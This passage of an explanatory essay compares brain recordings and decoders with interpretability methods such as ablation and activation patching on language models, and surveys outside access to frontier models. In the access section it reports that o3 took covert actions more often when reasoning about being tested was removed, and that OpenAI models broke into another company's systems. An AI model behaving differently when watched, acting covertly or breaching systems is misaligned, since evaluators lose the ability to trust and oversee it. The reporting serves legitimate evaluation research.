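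Nature Medicine published the peer-reviewed version in November 2026 as Hahn's *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*. Several counts changed, but the main results did not.

| Measure | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and arrays | 14 and 20 | 14 and 20 |
| Recording sessions | 2,319 | 2,289 |
| Sessions for testing decoding | 634 | 729 |
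| Longest recording period | 7.6 years | 7.3 years |
| Average share of electrodes with spikes | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Average decline | "7%" | 7 percentage points |
| Arrays with useful decoding throughout | 11 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

The published wording of the decline is clearer. A fall from 41% to 34% is seven percentage points, but it means about 17% of the electrodes that worked at first had stopped working. NEWSru.co.il's headline, *Мозговые имплантаты сохраняют работоспособность более семи лет* (2026), means "Brain implants keep working for more than seven years", but seven years is the longest follow-up, and the average in the preprint was 2.8 years. The study is good evidence that Utah arrays can work for several years, but much weaker evidence about what usually happens after seven.

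### The share of the brain that an implant records

If 35.6% of an implant's 256 electrodes work, it has about 91 working sites. If each site records one neuron, the implant records 91 of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or roughly one in a billion. An implant with 1,024 channels records more, but how many more depends on how many channels work and how many neurons each one records.

| Assumptions | Neurons recorded | Share of the brain's neurons |
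|---|---|---|
| 256 channels, 35.6% working, one neuron each | 91 | 1 in 945 million |
| 1,024 channels, 35.6% working, one neuron each | 365 | 1 in 236 million |
| 1,024 channels, 35.6% working, three neurons each | 1,094 | 1 in 79 million |
| 1,024 channels, all working, five neurons each | 5,120 | 1 in 17 million |

It is harsh to measure a device that controls a cursor against the whole brain. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and around 16 billion are in the cortex. It might be fairer to compare an array with the tissue directly beneath it. A patch of cortex 4 mm square and 2.5 mm deep has a volume of 40 cubic millimetres and, at the middle density, contains 1.6 million neurons. An array with 34 working sites and one neuron at each would record about one in 47,000 of them.

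The language model imagined in the previous section had 5 million artificial neurons. A recording that covered one in 945 million of them would include 0.005 of a neuron on average, so it would almost certainly be empty. If researchers recorded the same number of neurons, 91, they would have one in every 55,000. Whether that would be useful depends on which neurons they were and what the model was doing.

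### Which neurons electrodes miss

Electrodes are more likely to record large neurons than small ones, because large neurons produce stronger electric fields outside the cell and can be detected from further away. In the cortex, recordings therefore favour large pyramidal cells, which send signals to other regions, over many of the small cells that inhibit their neighbours.

Electrodes also detect only neurons that fire. A neuron that fires once a minute produces only ten spikes in a ten-minute recording, which may be too few for a spike-sorting program to recognise as a cluster. Under the BrainGate study's criterion, an electrode with only that neuron nearby would count as not working. Quiet neurons may be one reason electrodes detect so few of the hundreds of cells within range. They matter if they respond strongly to rare events, which a short recording is unlikely to include.

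The choice of site adds another bias. Surgeons put 19 of the 20 BrainGate arrays in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand, and one in a nearby frontal region. A Utah array needs a fairly flat, accessible piece of cortex away from large blood vessels, but about two-thirds of the human cortex lies inside folds. The needles on an array are all the same length, so most of the tips end up at similar depths. Needles of 1 to 1.5 mm do not reach the deepest layers of the motor cortex, which can be over 3 mm thick. Longer threads and Neuropixels probes can reach deeper, but a surgeon still has to choose where they go in.

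The participants were also unusual in that all had paralysis, and six of the 14 had ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. Hahn and colleagues found no clear sign that recordings from the participants with ALS were worse than the others', but they had too few participants to be sure.

### How fast recordings are growing

Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, collected 56 studies from five decades and plotted how many neurons each recorded at once. The number had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, going from 100 neurons to 86 billion would take almost 30 doublings, or about 220 years.

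The number of neurons recorded at once has since grown much faster in animals, mostly because of microscopes. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically modify neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. Manley and colleagues (2024) used it to record up to a million neurons across the cortex of a mouse. This is about one in 70 of the neurons in a mouse's brain and among the largest recordings in any mammal. The larval zebrafish has a transparent brain with only about 100,000 neurons, and researchers have imaged more than 80% of them.

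Calcium imaging gains coverage partly by giving up resolution in time. At the largest scales, the microscope takes at most a few images per second, and the glow outlasts the spikes that caused it, so researchers cannot pick out each spike. Electrodes can detect individual spikes, but the largest electrode recordings in mice, which use several Neuropixels probes at once, reach only a few thousand neurons. Calcium imaging also requires genetic modification and a clear view of the tissue, so for now it cannot increase coverage in people.

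### Why a small sample can be enough

Implants work despite recording from only one in a billion neurons, so such low coverage is less limiting than it sounds. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) argue that the number of neurons researchers need to record depends mainly on how complex the task is, and hardly at all on how many neurons the brain has.

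Their argument treats the activity of N neurons at one moment as N numbers, or a point in a space with N dimensions. As a monkey reaches for a target, the point moves along a path. In principle the path could wander through all N dimensions. But if the task is simple and the activity changes smoothly, the path cannot visit many distinct patterns. Leaving out a constant, the number of dimensions it can occupy is at most

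task complexity = (L₁/λ₁) × (L₂/λ₂) × …

Each L is the range over which one aspect of the task varies, and each λ is how far that aspect must change before the activity looks substantially different. Suppose reaches last 600 milliseconds and can go in any direction around a circle, and the activity changes substantially every 200 milliseconds and with every 90 degrees of direction. The complexity is then (600/200) × (360/90) = 12, so recording even a million neurons would reveal only about a dozen independent patterns.

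The next step concerns how many neurons are enough to recover those patterns. If each pattern is spread across many neurons, a random sample of neurons gives a smaller version of the same path, with the distances between its points roughly intact. For a given number of task variables, the sample size M grows approximately as

M ∝ log(task complexity) / ε²

where ε is the error in those distances that a researcher will accept. Raising the complexity from 12 to 144 doubles its logarithm, and so doubles the number of neurons needed. Halving the acceptable error quadruples it. An opinion poll works in a similar way: 1,000 randomly chosen people give about as good an estimate for a country of 300 million as for one of 3 million.

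Cursor control fits this account well, because a two-dimensional direction is simple to recover and neurons throughout the hand area carry some information about it. The BrainGate results also show diminishing returns from extra electrodes. Hahn and colleagues repeatedly picked random subsets of electrodes and found that dSNR grew roughly with the logarithm of the subset's size, so going from 48 to 96 electrodes helped about as much as going from 96 to 192. If every electrode supplied equally good information with independent noise, dSNR would grow with the square root of the number of electrodes, which is eventually much faster. Electrodes on the same array probably share noise or duplicate one another's information.

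Hahn and colleagues tested at most 192 electrodes, but they extended the logarithmic trend to 1,024 and projected that four arrays would reach at least 70% of the mouse value. Weak arrays would gain little. For example, an array with a dSNR of 2 at 96 electrodes and a gain of 0.3 per doubling would need about 14 doublings, or nearly two million electrodes, to reach 6.29. A person with such an array would benefit far more from a better position or a cleaner signal than from more electrodes.

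Gao and Ganguli's argument is less reassuring when only a few specialised neurons carry the relevant information. Suppose only 100 of the 1.6 million neurons under an array respond to something a researcher wants to detect. The chance that a random sample of 34 neurons includes even one of them is about 0.2%. The argument also depends on sampling from the right population. If a researcher wants to know how a person recognises a face, adding electrodes in the hand area cannot make up for missing neurons elsewhere.

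Noise also raises the number of neurons required. Gao and Ganguli were mainly explaining experiments that averaged many repetitions of the same movement. A brain-computer interface has to work from a single attempt, so it needs extra neurons to reduce the noise, as averaging does in the laboratory. Speech, with its many sounds and combinations, is a more complex task than moving a cursor, which helps explain why speech implants have tended to use more electrodes.

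Finally, the argument applies to a particular task, but an animal outside a controlled experiment does many things at once. Manley and colleagues recorded spontaneously behaving mice and found that the number of dimensions they could reliably detect kept rising as they included more neurons, up to the full million. About half of the variation in activity fell within 16 dimensions that tracked the animal's behaviour. The rest was spread over many more dimensions, most with no obvious connection to what the mouse was doing or sensing. A sample of 91 neurons might capture much of the half that tracked behaviour, but it cannot distinguish more than 91 dimensions.

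## What researchers can repeat, change and trace in brains and in networks

Researchers can use signals from a few dozen electrodes to predict movement well enough to steer a cursor, without knowing how the brain produces that movement. To find causes, they need enough access to repeat a run, change something inside the brain or network, and trace which parts influence which.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, was probably the first to state clearly how studying artificial networks differs from studying brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists six advantages he has over neuroscientists, though he admits he knows little about neuroscience. Most of his examples come from InceptionV1, a network that recognises images. Not all of the advantages apply to language models.

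### Recording every neuron and reading the wiring

Olah first points out that researchers can record every artificial neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, and he describes recordings over millions of images as routine. The recordings contain no noise and the neurons don't tire. Researchers who forgot to save something can go back to the same neurons, which will not have changed. The nearest equivalent in neuroscience is calcium imaging, which has reached a million neurons in a mouse.

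Language models keep this advantage, but nobody can record a network's response to every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any set of recordings.

Researchers also have the network's wiring. To get the wiring of a piece of brain, a neuroscientist has to slice the tissue, photograph it with an electron microscope and trace each fibre. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Olah says the map would still lack the weights, meaning how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, though the size and shape of a synapse give clues to both. Slicing also destroys the tissue, so no one can test an idea about the circuit on the circuit itself. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural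 Networks*, add that a full map of the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

With a language model, every weight is available, but the weights are harder to read than in an image network. In InceptionV1, a weight links a neuron directly to one in the next layer. In a transformer, neurons influence one another through the residual stream, so a neuron in layer 5 can affect one in layer 60. Leaving out the rescaling step, the strength of their direct link is

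link = out₁ × in₁ + out₂ × in₂ + … + outₙ × inₙ

Here outᵢ is how much the earlier neuron adds to the i-th number in the stream per unit of its activation, and inᵢ is the later neuron's weight on that number. Suppose the earlier neuron adds 2 to one number and −1 to another, and the later neuron weights them by 0.5 and 1. The link is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the earlier neuron has no direct effect on the later one, even though both use the same part of the stream.

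GPT-3, a language model whose architecture OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers with 49,152 MLP neurons each. That makes about 4.7 million neurons and roughly 11 trillion links between neurons in different layers. Attention adds another difficulty, because the model recalculates for each text how strongly one token's vector affects another's. The weights contain the rule for calculating these strengths, but a researcher has to run the model on the text to get their values.

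Another advantage Olah describes has largely disappeared. An image network like InceptionV1 uses copies of the same neuron at every position in the picture, so a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. By Olah's count, this leaves only about 1,000 different neurons in the network's early vision, compared with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. Neuroscientists cannot shrink the problem this way, because every cell is different, even though neighbouring patches of visual cortex have similar layouts.

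Transformers share weights along the text, so the same neurons process every token. They don't normally share weights between layers, which leaves all 4.7 million of GPT-3's neurons to study. At one minute per neuron, a person could study Olah's 1,000 in about two working days, but GPT-3's would take about 39 working years.

### From correlation to cause

Recordings can mislead a researcher about what a neuron detects. If an artificial neuron is active whenever a picture contains a dog's head, it might detect the whole head, an ear, a patch of fur or something in the background that often appears with dogs. Olah's remedy is feature visualisation. A program starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. If a complete dog's head emerges, the neuron probably responds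 to complete heads. If only an eye emerges, it responds mainly to eyes. Researchers usually add constraints that make the picture look more natural, and these can affect what appears.

Neuroscientists can't calculate how each pixel would affect a living neuron, so some train an artificial network to predict the neuron's responses, optimise an image for that network, and then show the image to an animal. Olah doubts that this establishes causes as well as optimising an image directly for the neuron being studied, since part of the image may excite the artificial network without affecting the real neuron.

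Feature visualisation works less well in language models because it relies on small changes to the input, such as making a pixel 1% brighter, and text is made of separate tokens with no small steps between them. A program can instead optimise the vectors that enter the first layer, but the result usually doesn't match any real text. It can also try swapping whole tokens, which often produces gibberish. More often, researchers collect the real passages on which a neuron is most active. Those passages have many properties at once, so it is hard to tell which of them the neuron responds to, and this is the problem feature visualisation was supposed to solve.

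Researchers can establish causes more directly by changing the neurons and seeing what happens. The oldest evidence of this kind in neuroscience comes from lesions, or areas of damage. If a stroke leaves someone unable to form sentences, the lost tissue was probably involved in forming them. But the damage follows blood vessels rather than the boundaries between functions, it is often permanent, and doctors seldom have recordings from before the stroke. Surgeons can disrupt tissue temporarily by passing a small current through the cortex of an awake patient, which helps them avoid language areas when they remove a tumour. The current affects all the neurons near the electrode, as well as fibres passing by.

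Optogenetics is more precise. Researchers use a virus to give certain neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch those neurons on or off reversibly, within milliseconds. The method usually targets a type of cell rather than individual cells. Because it requires genetic modification, researchers use it almost entirely in animals.

Olah compares optogenetics with experiments on artificial networks, where he can set any neuron to any value or edit a single weight. By the time he wrote, other researchers had removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off particular neurons. They had also made a game-playing agent blind to one enemy without damaging its other skills. One group had rewritten a large part of a vision network from scratch and put the new version into the model. These experiments harm no animals and need no approval from an ethics board,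 although Olah thinks people should consider whether artificial networks might one day deserve moral concern.

Exact intervention carries over fully to language models, and two forms of it, ablation and activation patching, are now standard.

### Ablation and activation patching on a small example

Ablation means switching off part of a network, usually by setting its output to zero, and seeing what changes. Activation patching replaces the output with one saved from a different run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference using a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

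Suppose a simple model has only three possible next words, "Rome", "Paris" and "the", and picks the one with the highest score. Component A adds 3 to the score for "Rome" if the text mentions the Colosseum, and 3 to the score for "Paris" if it mentions the Louvre. Component B adds 4 to the scores for both cities when a place should come next. The word "the" always scores 5. The model therefore completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome", which scores 7 against 4 for "Paris" and 5 for "the", and completes the Louvre prompt with "Paris".

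To ablate a component, a researcher runs the Colosseum prompt once normally and once with that component's output set to zero. Patching has a few more steps:

1. Run "The Louvre is in" and save the outputs of A and B.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in" and note the scores.
3. Run "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite A's output with the one saved from the Louvre run.
4. Compare the scores from steps 2 and 3.
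5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with B instead of A.

| Run of "The Colosseum is in" | Rome | Paris | the | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 | 4 | 5 | Rome |
| A set to zero | 4 | 4 | 5 | the |
| B set to zero | 3 | 0 | 5 | the |
| A set to its average over both prompts | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 | Rome and Paris tie |
| A copied from the Louvre run | 4 | 7 | 5 | Paris |
| B copied from the Louvre run | 7 | 4 | 5 | Rome |

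Setting either component to zero changes the answer to "the". This shows that both matter but not which one recognises the landmark. Patching shows which one does, because the two prompts differ only in the landmark. Copying A changes the answer to "Paris", and copying B leaves it unchanged.

The other prompt determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as an alternative source, which would pick out the parts of a model that track the prompt's language. Patching will not reveal a component that behaves the same way on both prompts, however important it is.

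Researchers often measure the effect with the difference d between two scores, here Rome's minus Paris's:

effect = (d unchanged − d patched) / (d unchanged − d source)

The unchanged run has d = 3 and the Louvre run, the source, has d = −3. Patching A gives (3 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 1, which is the whole difference between the prompts. Patching B gives (3 − 3) / 6 = 0. In a real model, the effect of one component usually falls between 0 and 1.

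Zero is also a rather arbitrary replacement for a component's output. The component may never output zero in normal use, so later layers can receive an input unlike any in training, and their errors may come more from the unfamiliar input than from the missing information. Using the component's average output instead reduces this problem. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for interpretability, recommends zero ablation only when a researcher has no contrasting pair of inputs.

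The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. In the example, the researcher copied from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run to see what would break the correct answer. This is called noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising copies a component from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run to test whether it is sufficient to restore "Rome".

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a network outputs "Rome" only if two components both detect the Colosseum. Noising either one breaks the answer, so the researcher finds both. Denoising only one doesn't restore the answer, because the other still has the wrong value. If instead each component is sufficient, noising one has no effect because the other still produces the answer, while denoising either one restores "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda report that real transformers contain both arrangements,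 including backup parts that take over when another part fails.

A component may also affect the output only through another component. Path patching tests this by changing what one component passes to a single later component while leaving everything else unchanged. Neuroscientists can do something similar with optogenetics by shining light only where the axons from one region reach another. But no brain experiment can make every neuron in a region repeat exactly what it did when the animal saw a different picture, whereas patching can do the equivalent in a network.

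Researchers can misinterpret the results of even exact interventions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models with up to 6 billion weights and found that the choice of measure or method of disrupting the prompt could change the interpretation. The Transmitter warns of "localization illusions", in which an intervention wrongly ties a function to one part of a network, and adds that researchers can sometimes change the same output by editing weights elsewhere. A successful patch is good evidence that certain activations affect the answer on certain prompts, but weaker evidence that the function is located where those activations occur.

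### Why an exact replay makes the comparison clean

When a researcher patches A, the model processes the same text with the same weights as in the original run. Every activation that A cannot influence therefore stays the same, and any change in the scores must come from the patch.

A person who sees a picture twice is in a slightly different state the second time, because they remember it, have grown tired or are thinking about something else. Neurons can produce different spikes even in identical experiments. According to He and colleagues, the same neuron may also play different roles in different situations. Neuroscientists have to average over many trials to separate the effect of an intervention from this variation.

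Suppose a neuron's spike count varies between trials with a standard deviation of 3, and silencing another group of neurons lowers the average count by 1. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the researcher needs

n = 2 × (2 × 3 / 1)² = 72

trials with silencing and 72 without. Even then, the result is only an average, and nobody can say what the neuron would have done on a particular trial if the researcher had left the other group alone. With an artificial network, two runs are enough to measure the effect on one prompt.

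Repeating a run exactly takes some care when a language model writes text. The program usually picks each token partly at random, so researchers fix the random numbers or feed in the same text every time. Chips may also add numbers in a different order from run to run, which slightly changes the rounding and can occasionally decide which token is picked when two are nearly tied.

The result may also be narrow, since patching is evidence only about the kind of prompts the researcher used. Researchers who study models therefore need many different prompts, though they don't need to repeat the same one 72 times. The number of runs also grows quickly. With a six-token prompt, patching each of GPT-3's 96 layers at each token takes 576 runs, and patching every MLP neuron separately would take about 28 million. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise starting with large pieces, such as the residual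 stream at one layer, and moving to smaller ones later. Faster approximations also exist for large models.

### The cost of storing everything

GPT-3's residual stream has a width of 12,288, which means that each layer leaves 12,288 numbers for each token. If each number takes two bytes, the record for one token takes

96 × 12,288 × 2 = 2,359,296 bytes, or about 2.4 MB

Storing GPT-3's residual stream for a million tokens, roughly the length of eight novels, would take about 2.4 TB, while the text would fit in about 4 MB. The MLP neurons' activations would take another 9.4 TB. For the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, the residual stream alone would take about 700,000 TB.

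Researchers can avoid storing most of this data because the runs are repeatable. They can keep the text, save only the layers they are studying, and recalculate the rest when they need it. A neuroscientist who throws away a recording can't get it back. But recalculating requires the model's weights and computers that can run it. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at two bytes each, and OpenAI published the model's shape but not its weights.

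### Who can look inside which model

The last advantage Olah lists is that researchers everywhere can study the same network. Anyone can check his team's finding that the InceptionV1 neuron labelled 4c:447 detects cars. Neuroscientists at another university can't examine the neuron a colleague has described, and the colleague will soon lose it too, when the electrode shifts or the patient goes home. *C. elegans* comes closest to providing a shared brain, because its 302 neurons have the same names and similar connections in every worm.

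Outside researchers have this advantage only with open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret. When a company updates or withdraws one of these models, outsiders may no longer be able to repeat even experiments that rely only on its replies.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model: black-box, grey-box (partial) and white-box (full).

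| Access | What a researcher can do | Who has it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The public and most outside evaluators |
| Partial | Also see some internal values, such as token probabilities or activations, or retrain the model on chosen data | Some outside researchers, by agreement |
| Full | See and change all activations, and retrain the model in any way | Authorised staff at the developer, and anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power |

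Ablation and patching require full access, since the researcher must change activations as well as see them. A company can give outsiders this access without handing over the weights, either by running the experiments they request on its own servers or by having them work in its offices.

Companies worry that access will reveal trade secrets, and even token probabilities can reveal some. A model like GPT-3 computes these probabilities from scores for about 50,000 tokens, which it calculates by multiplying a vector of 12,288 numbers by a fixed matrix. The scores can therefore vary in at most 12,288 independent ways, and someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out the length of the vector, which is the model's width.

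Outsiders have mostly had black-box access. OpenAI has given some testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' written reasoning, but none of these includes activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes partial and full access as "currently highly limited". Outsiders also get little time. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

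Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that reading models' replies is no longer enough, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo evaluates models and would benefit from the access it asks for, but it has experimental evidence. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the o3 model. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. These edits resemble ablation, but they change text instead of activations, and ordinary black-box access does not allow them.

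In 2026, some outsiders gained a different kind of access by working inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment to March, when one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. In the summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had broken into another company's systems, but the two groups could not query the model involved.

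On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". This means access to a company's systems, staff and documents, but it doesn't necessarily let evaluators patch activations. They also may not be able to publish what they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

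OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's task is the closest to Olah's work. Its researchers will analyse the insides of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the programme is much narrower than the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

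### fMRI, electrodes and open weights compared

An outsider with black-box access to a model can repeat and vary prompts endlessly but can't record the model's internal activity, and in that respect is worse off than a neuroscientist with a scanner. A fair comparison with the brain therefore requires a model with open weights.

| | fMRI | Electrodes in the cortex | Model with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
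| Resolution in space | Usually one to a few millimetres, with many thousands of neurons per value | Single neurons | Single artificial neurons |
| Resolution in time | Seconds | Milliseconds | Each layer at each token |
| Coverage | Whole brain | A tiny fraction of neurons, all near the electrode tips | Whole network |
| Noise | Scanner noise, breathing, heartbeat and head movement | Electrical noise, shifting electrodes and errors in spike sorting | Only tiny rounding differences |
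| Repeatability | Same task, but the brain's state differs each time | Same task, but the brain's state differs and electrodes wear out | Exact replay, apart from rounding |
| Intervention | None without a separate tool, such as magnetic stimulation | Some can pass a current, which affects all the tissue nearby | Any activation or weight, reversibly |
| Wiring | Not recorded | Not recorded, apart from hints when neurons fire in close sequence | Every connection and its weight |

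## What has been decoded from partial brain recordings

Researchers have turned brain activity into readable sentences with fMRI and with implanted electrodes, though both give them far less access than they have to an open-weight model. They use decoders, which are models that learn to infer a stimulus, word or intention from recorded activity. Most successful decoders also use a language model, which supplies knowledge about what people tend to say and can make the recording look more informative than it is.

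### Bayes' rule and the language model

Bayes' rule describes how to combine the two:

P(sentence | recording) ∝ P(recording | sentence) × P(sentence)

The left side is the probability of a sentence given the recording. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability of the recording if that sentence were the right one. The second factor, the prior, is the probability of the sentence before anyone looks at the recording, and a language model can supply it. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The decoder multiplies the two factors for each candidate sentence, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

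Suppose someone with a speech implant tries to say either "The dog began to bark" or "The dog began to park". People make the sounds b and p in nearly the same way, so the recording is ambiguous, but it fits "park" three times as well as "bark".

| Candidate | Fit of the recording | Prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bark" | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 98.5% |
| "park" | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 1.5% |

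The decoder outputs "bark", even though the brain recording favours the other word, because the language model gives "bark" 200 times the probability. This will usually be correct, but a person telling a joke about a dog that drives would get the wrong word in a natural-sounding sentence. If the person repeated the word and each attempt gave the same independent 3-to-1 evidence, it would take five attempts to outweigh the prior, since 3⁵ = 243. If the electrodes failed and the recording fitted both words equally well, the decoder would still output "bark" and assign it a probability of 99.5%.

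A vocabulary of 125,000 words allows about 10⁵¹ ten-word sequences, far too many to score. Decoders therefore build a sentence gradually and keep a shortlist of the best candidates so far, a method called beam search. The language model usually helps choose the shortlist, so a decoder may never compare a very unusual sentence with the recording.

Some decoding works without a strong prior. *Consciousness and the Invention of Morel* describes early fMRI research in which Miyawaki and colleagues reconstructed simple images people were viewing, from 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, with no prior information about the image. Jack Gallant's group used a Bayesian decoder for photographs and films, which are far more complicated.

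### Stories decoded from fMRI

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2022) applied Bayes' rule to continuous speech in *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. Their full paper followed in Nature Neuroscience in 2023. Three people each spent 16 hours in a scanner over 15 sessions, listening to podcasts and radio stories, according to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*. The researchers used these data to train an encoding model for each person. An encoding model does the reverse of a decoder: it predicts how each voxel will respond to a given series of words, which supplies the likelihood. The prior came from GPT-1, a language model OpenAI released in 2018.

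The Decoder, a technology news site, outlines how the system then reconstructs a new story:

1. The language model suggests several ways to continue each word sequence on the shortlist.
2. The encoding model predicts the brain activity that each extended sequence would produce.
3. The system compares these predictions with the actual recording.
4. It keeps the sequences that fit best and returns to the first step.

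Because the blood response is slow, one fMRI image can reflect up to about 20 words. The system predicts the blurred response to a whole sequence of words and compares that prediction with the recording, without trying to separate the individual words. Many different sequences fit about equally well, so the language model is important for choosing among them.

In an example from NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The topic is right, but the output changes "I" to "she" and adds that she has not started learning, which the original sentence does not say.

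This is a terrible result by word error rate, the usual standard for speech recognition. The rate is the number of words a system replaces, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in the original. In the example, the decoder got only "yet" right, replaced the other six of the seven original words and added three, for a rate of 129%. Matuschak (2023) gives an overall rate of 92–94% but considers it misleading, because the decoder is meant to capture the gist.

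Tang and colleagues therefore also compared meanings. At 72–82% of the time points in the stories, the decoded text was closer in meaning to the original than chance would predict. This is a weaker result than getting 72–82% of the text right, because a passage can score above chance and still be mostly wrong. The decoder also had trouble with pronouns and could not recover names of people or places.

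The same decoders worked to some extent on material that nobody had spoken aloud. When participants imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could identify the story from the output. When participants watched silent films, the output roughly described the events. Alexander Huth, who led the research, said at a press briefing, "I think we are decoding something that is deeper than language". In another test, participants heard two speakers at once and attended to one, and the decoder reconstructed that speaker's story.

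### Cooperation and decoders trained on other people

Tang and colleagues also tested whether their method could work on an unwilling person. Decoders trained on other people's data performed much worse than those trained on the participant's own. NIH makes the stronger claim that a decoder trained on one person cannot work on another.

While listening to a story, participants could also block their own decoders by naming or imagining animals, or by silently telling themselves a different story. The decoder then failed to reproduce what they were hearing, and Huth said that it "just kind of fell apart entirely". This is good evidence that a determined person can block this particular decoder for a short time, but weaker evidence that someone who is tired, distracted or unaware of the recording could do so.

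The need for many hours of personal data may also be temporary. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) trained decoders on reference participants, matched a new person's brain responses to theirs, and transferred the decoders to the new person. In a later journal version, the output was related in meaning to the stories even when the researchers had matched the responses using only silent films. The new person still had to lie in a scanner and pay attention to the films.

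Martin Schrimpf, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the 2023 study, expects decoders to need less customisation for each person as researchers learn what brains have in common. Huth expects the opposite, because more accurate decoders will depend on finer details that differ between people.

### Descriptions of watched and remembered videos

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) trained decoders on videos instead of speech. Six people each spent about 17 hours in the experiments. They watched 2,180 short videos, 72 of which Horikawa kept for testing. The scanner's voxels were 2 mm cubes.

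Other people had written 20 captions for every video. A language model converted each caption into semantic features, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Linear decoders learned to predict these numbers from each participant's voxels. To describe a new video, a program started from a meaningless placeholder and improved it over 100 rounds. In each round, a second language model suggested new words, and the program kept the versions whose features were closest to those decoded from the brain. The second model acts much like a prior because it determines which sentences the program tests, although the method doesn't explicitly multiply probabilities.

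In Horikawa's tests, the decoded descriptions identified the right video from 100 candidates about 50% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Participants then closed their eyes and recalled the test videos. Decoders trained on brain activity during viewing identified the recalled video nearly 40% of the time in the best participants. These figures come from averages over five viewings or recalls, though single recalls also gave usable results. Excluding the brain's language network made little difference, so the decoders were not just picking up participants' silent commentary on the videos.

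The recall result needs some caution. Participants had practised with the videos, and before each recall they read a description of the one to remember. Because the blood response is slow, some activity from reading could have carried over into the recall period. Accuracy was lower during reading than during recall, which suggests that the description does not explain the whole effect.

Horikawa also checked whether the language model had imposed the sentence structure. When he trained the decoders on captions with shuffled words, the same language model produced incoherent text. The decoded features also matched the original descriptions better than they matched reordered versions. The word order in the generated text therefore reflected the decoded features, but probably also what is typical of videos. Horikawa did not test scenes that reverse the usual relationship, such as a man biting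 a dog. He calls the method an "interpretive interface" rather than a literal reconstruction.

Non-invasive decoding has also moved towards single words. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025) uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and has much finer time resolution than fMRI. The decoder's errors are often close in meaning to the correct word. For the word "night", its top five answers were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed".

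### Attempted speech from implanted electrodes

Speech implants decode attempted speech, which is more specific than meaning. When a person with paralysis tries to speak, electrodes in the motor cortex record activity related to movements of the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, even if the muscles barely respond. During training, researchers show each sentence on a screen, so they know what the person is trying to say.

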